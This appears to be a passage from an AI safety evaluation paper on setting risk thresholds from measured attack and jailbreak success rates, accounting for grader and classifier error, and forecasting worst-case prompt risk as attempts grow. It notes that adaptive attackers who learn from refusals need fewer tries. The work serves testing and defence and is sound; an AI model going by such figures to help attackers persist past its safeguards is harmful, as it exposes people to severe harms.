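If the model fails on 2% of direct requests and the limit is 1 failure in a million requests, direct requests alone push it over the limit once they make up more than 1 in 20,000 of all requests. Below that share, the model may still exceed the limit because other types of request also cause failures. An attack that works 28% of the time would have to stay under 1 in 280,000.

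The threshold needs its own margin of error. If the 2% comes from 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3.1%, and the cautious threshold is 1 in 31,000. If people reread the 20 flagged failures and found five false alarms, the threshold would be 1 in 15,000. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports how many labels would have to change to erase a difference in failure rates between two test conditions, with 300 labels for each. A difference of 2.3 percentage points would vanish if 7 of the 600 labels changed, and one of 16.7 points only if 50 did.

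A threshold lets the outsider and the developer split the work. The outsider measures how often the model fails on the type, and the developer counts how often users send it. Counting a share of 1 in 20,000 to within 30% takes about 860,000 logged messages and no new replies, whereas measuring a failure rate of 1 in a million directly takes 43 million replies. But classifier errors can distort the developer's count, just as grader errors can distort the measured failure rate. A classifier that wrongly put 1 message in 10,000 into this type would triple the estimated share.

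For harms so severe that a single success counts, the number of attempts may be a better unit of exposure than a share of all messages. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries and a 95% chance in 150, however many other people use the model. When prompts differ, the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues estimates how much worse the worst prompt becomes as the number of prompts grows. From 900 test prompts about dangerous substances, it forecast the risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. A tester can report the number of prompts at which the forecast passes a set limit, which is meaningful even if nobody knows how many attackers there will be. The forecast holds only for attackers who keep writing the same kinds of prompts, and one who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer prompts.
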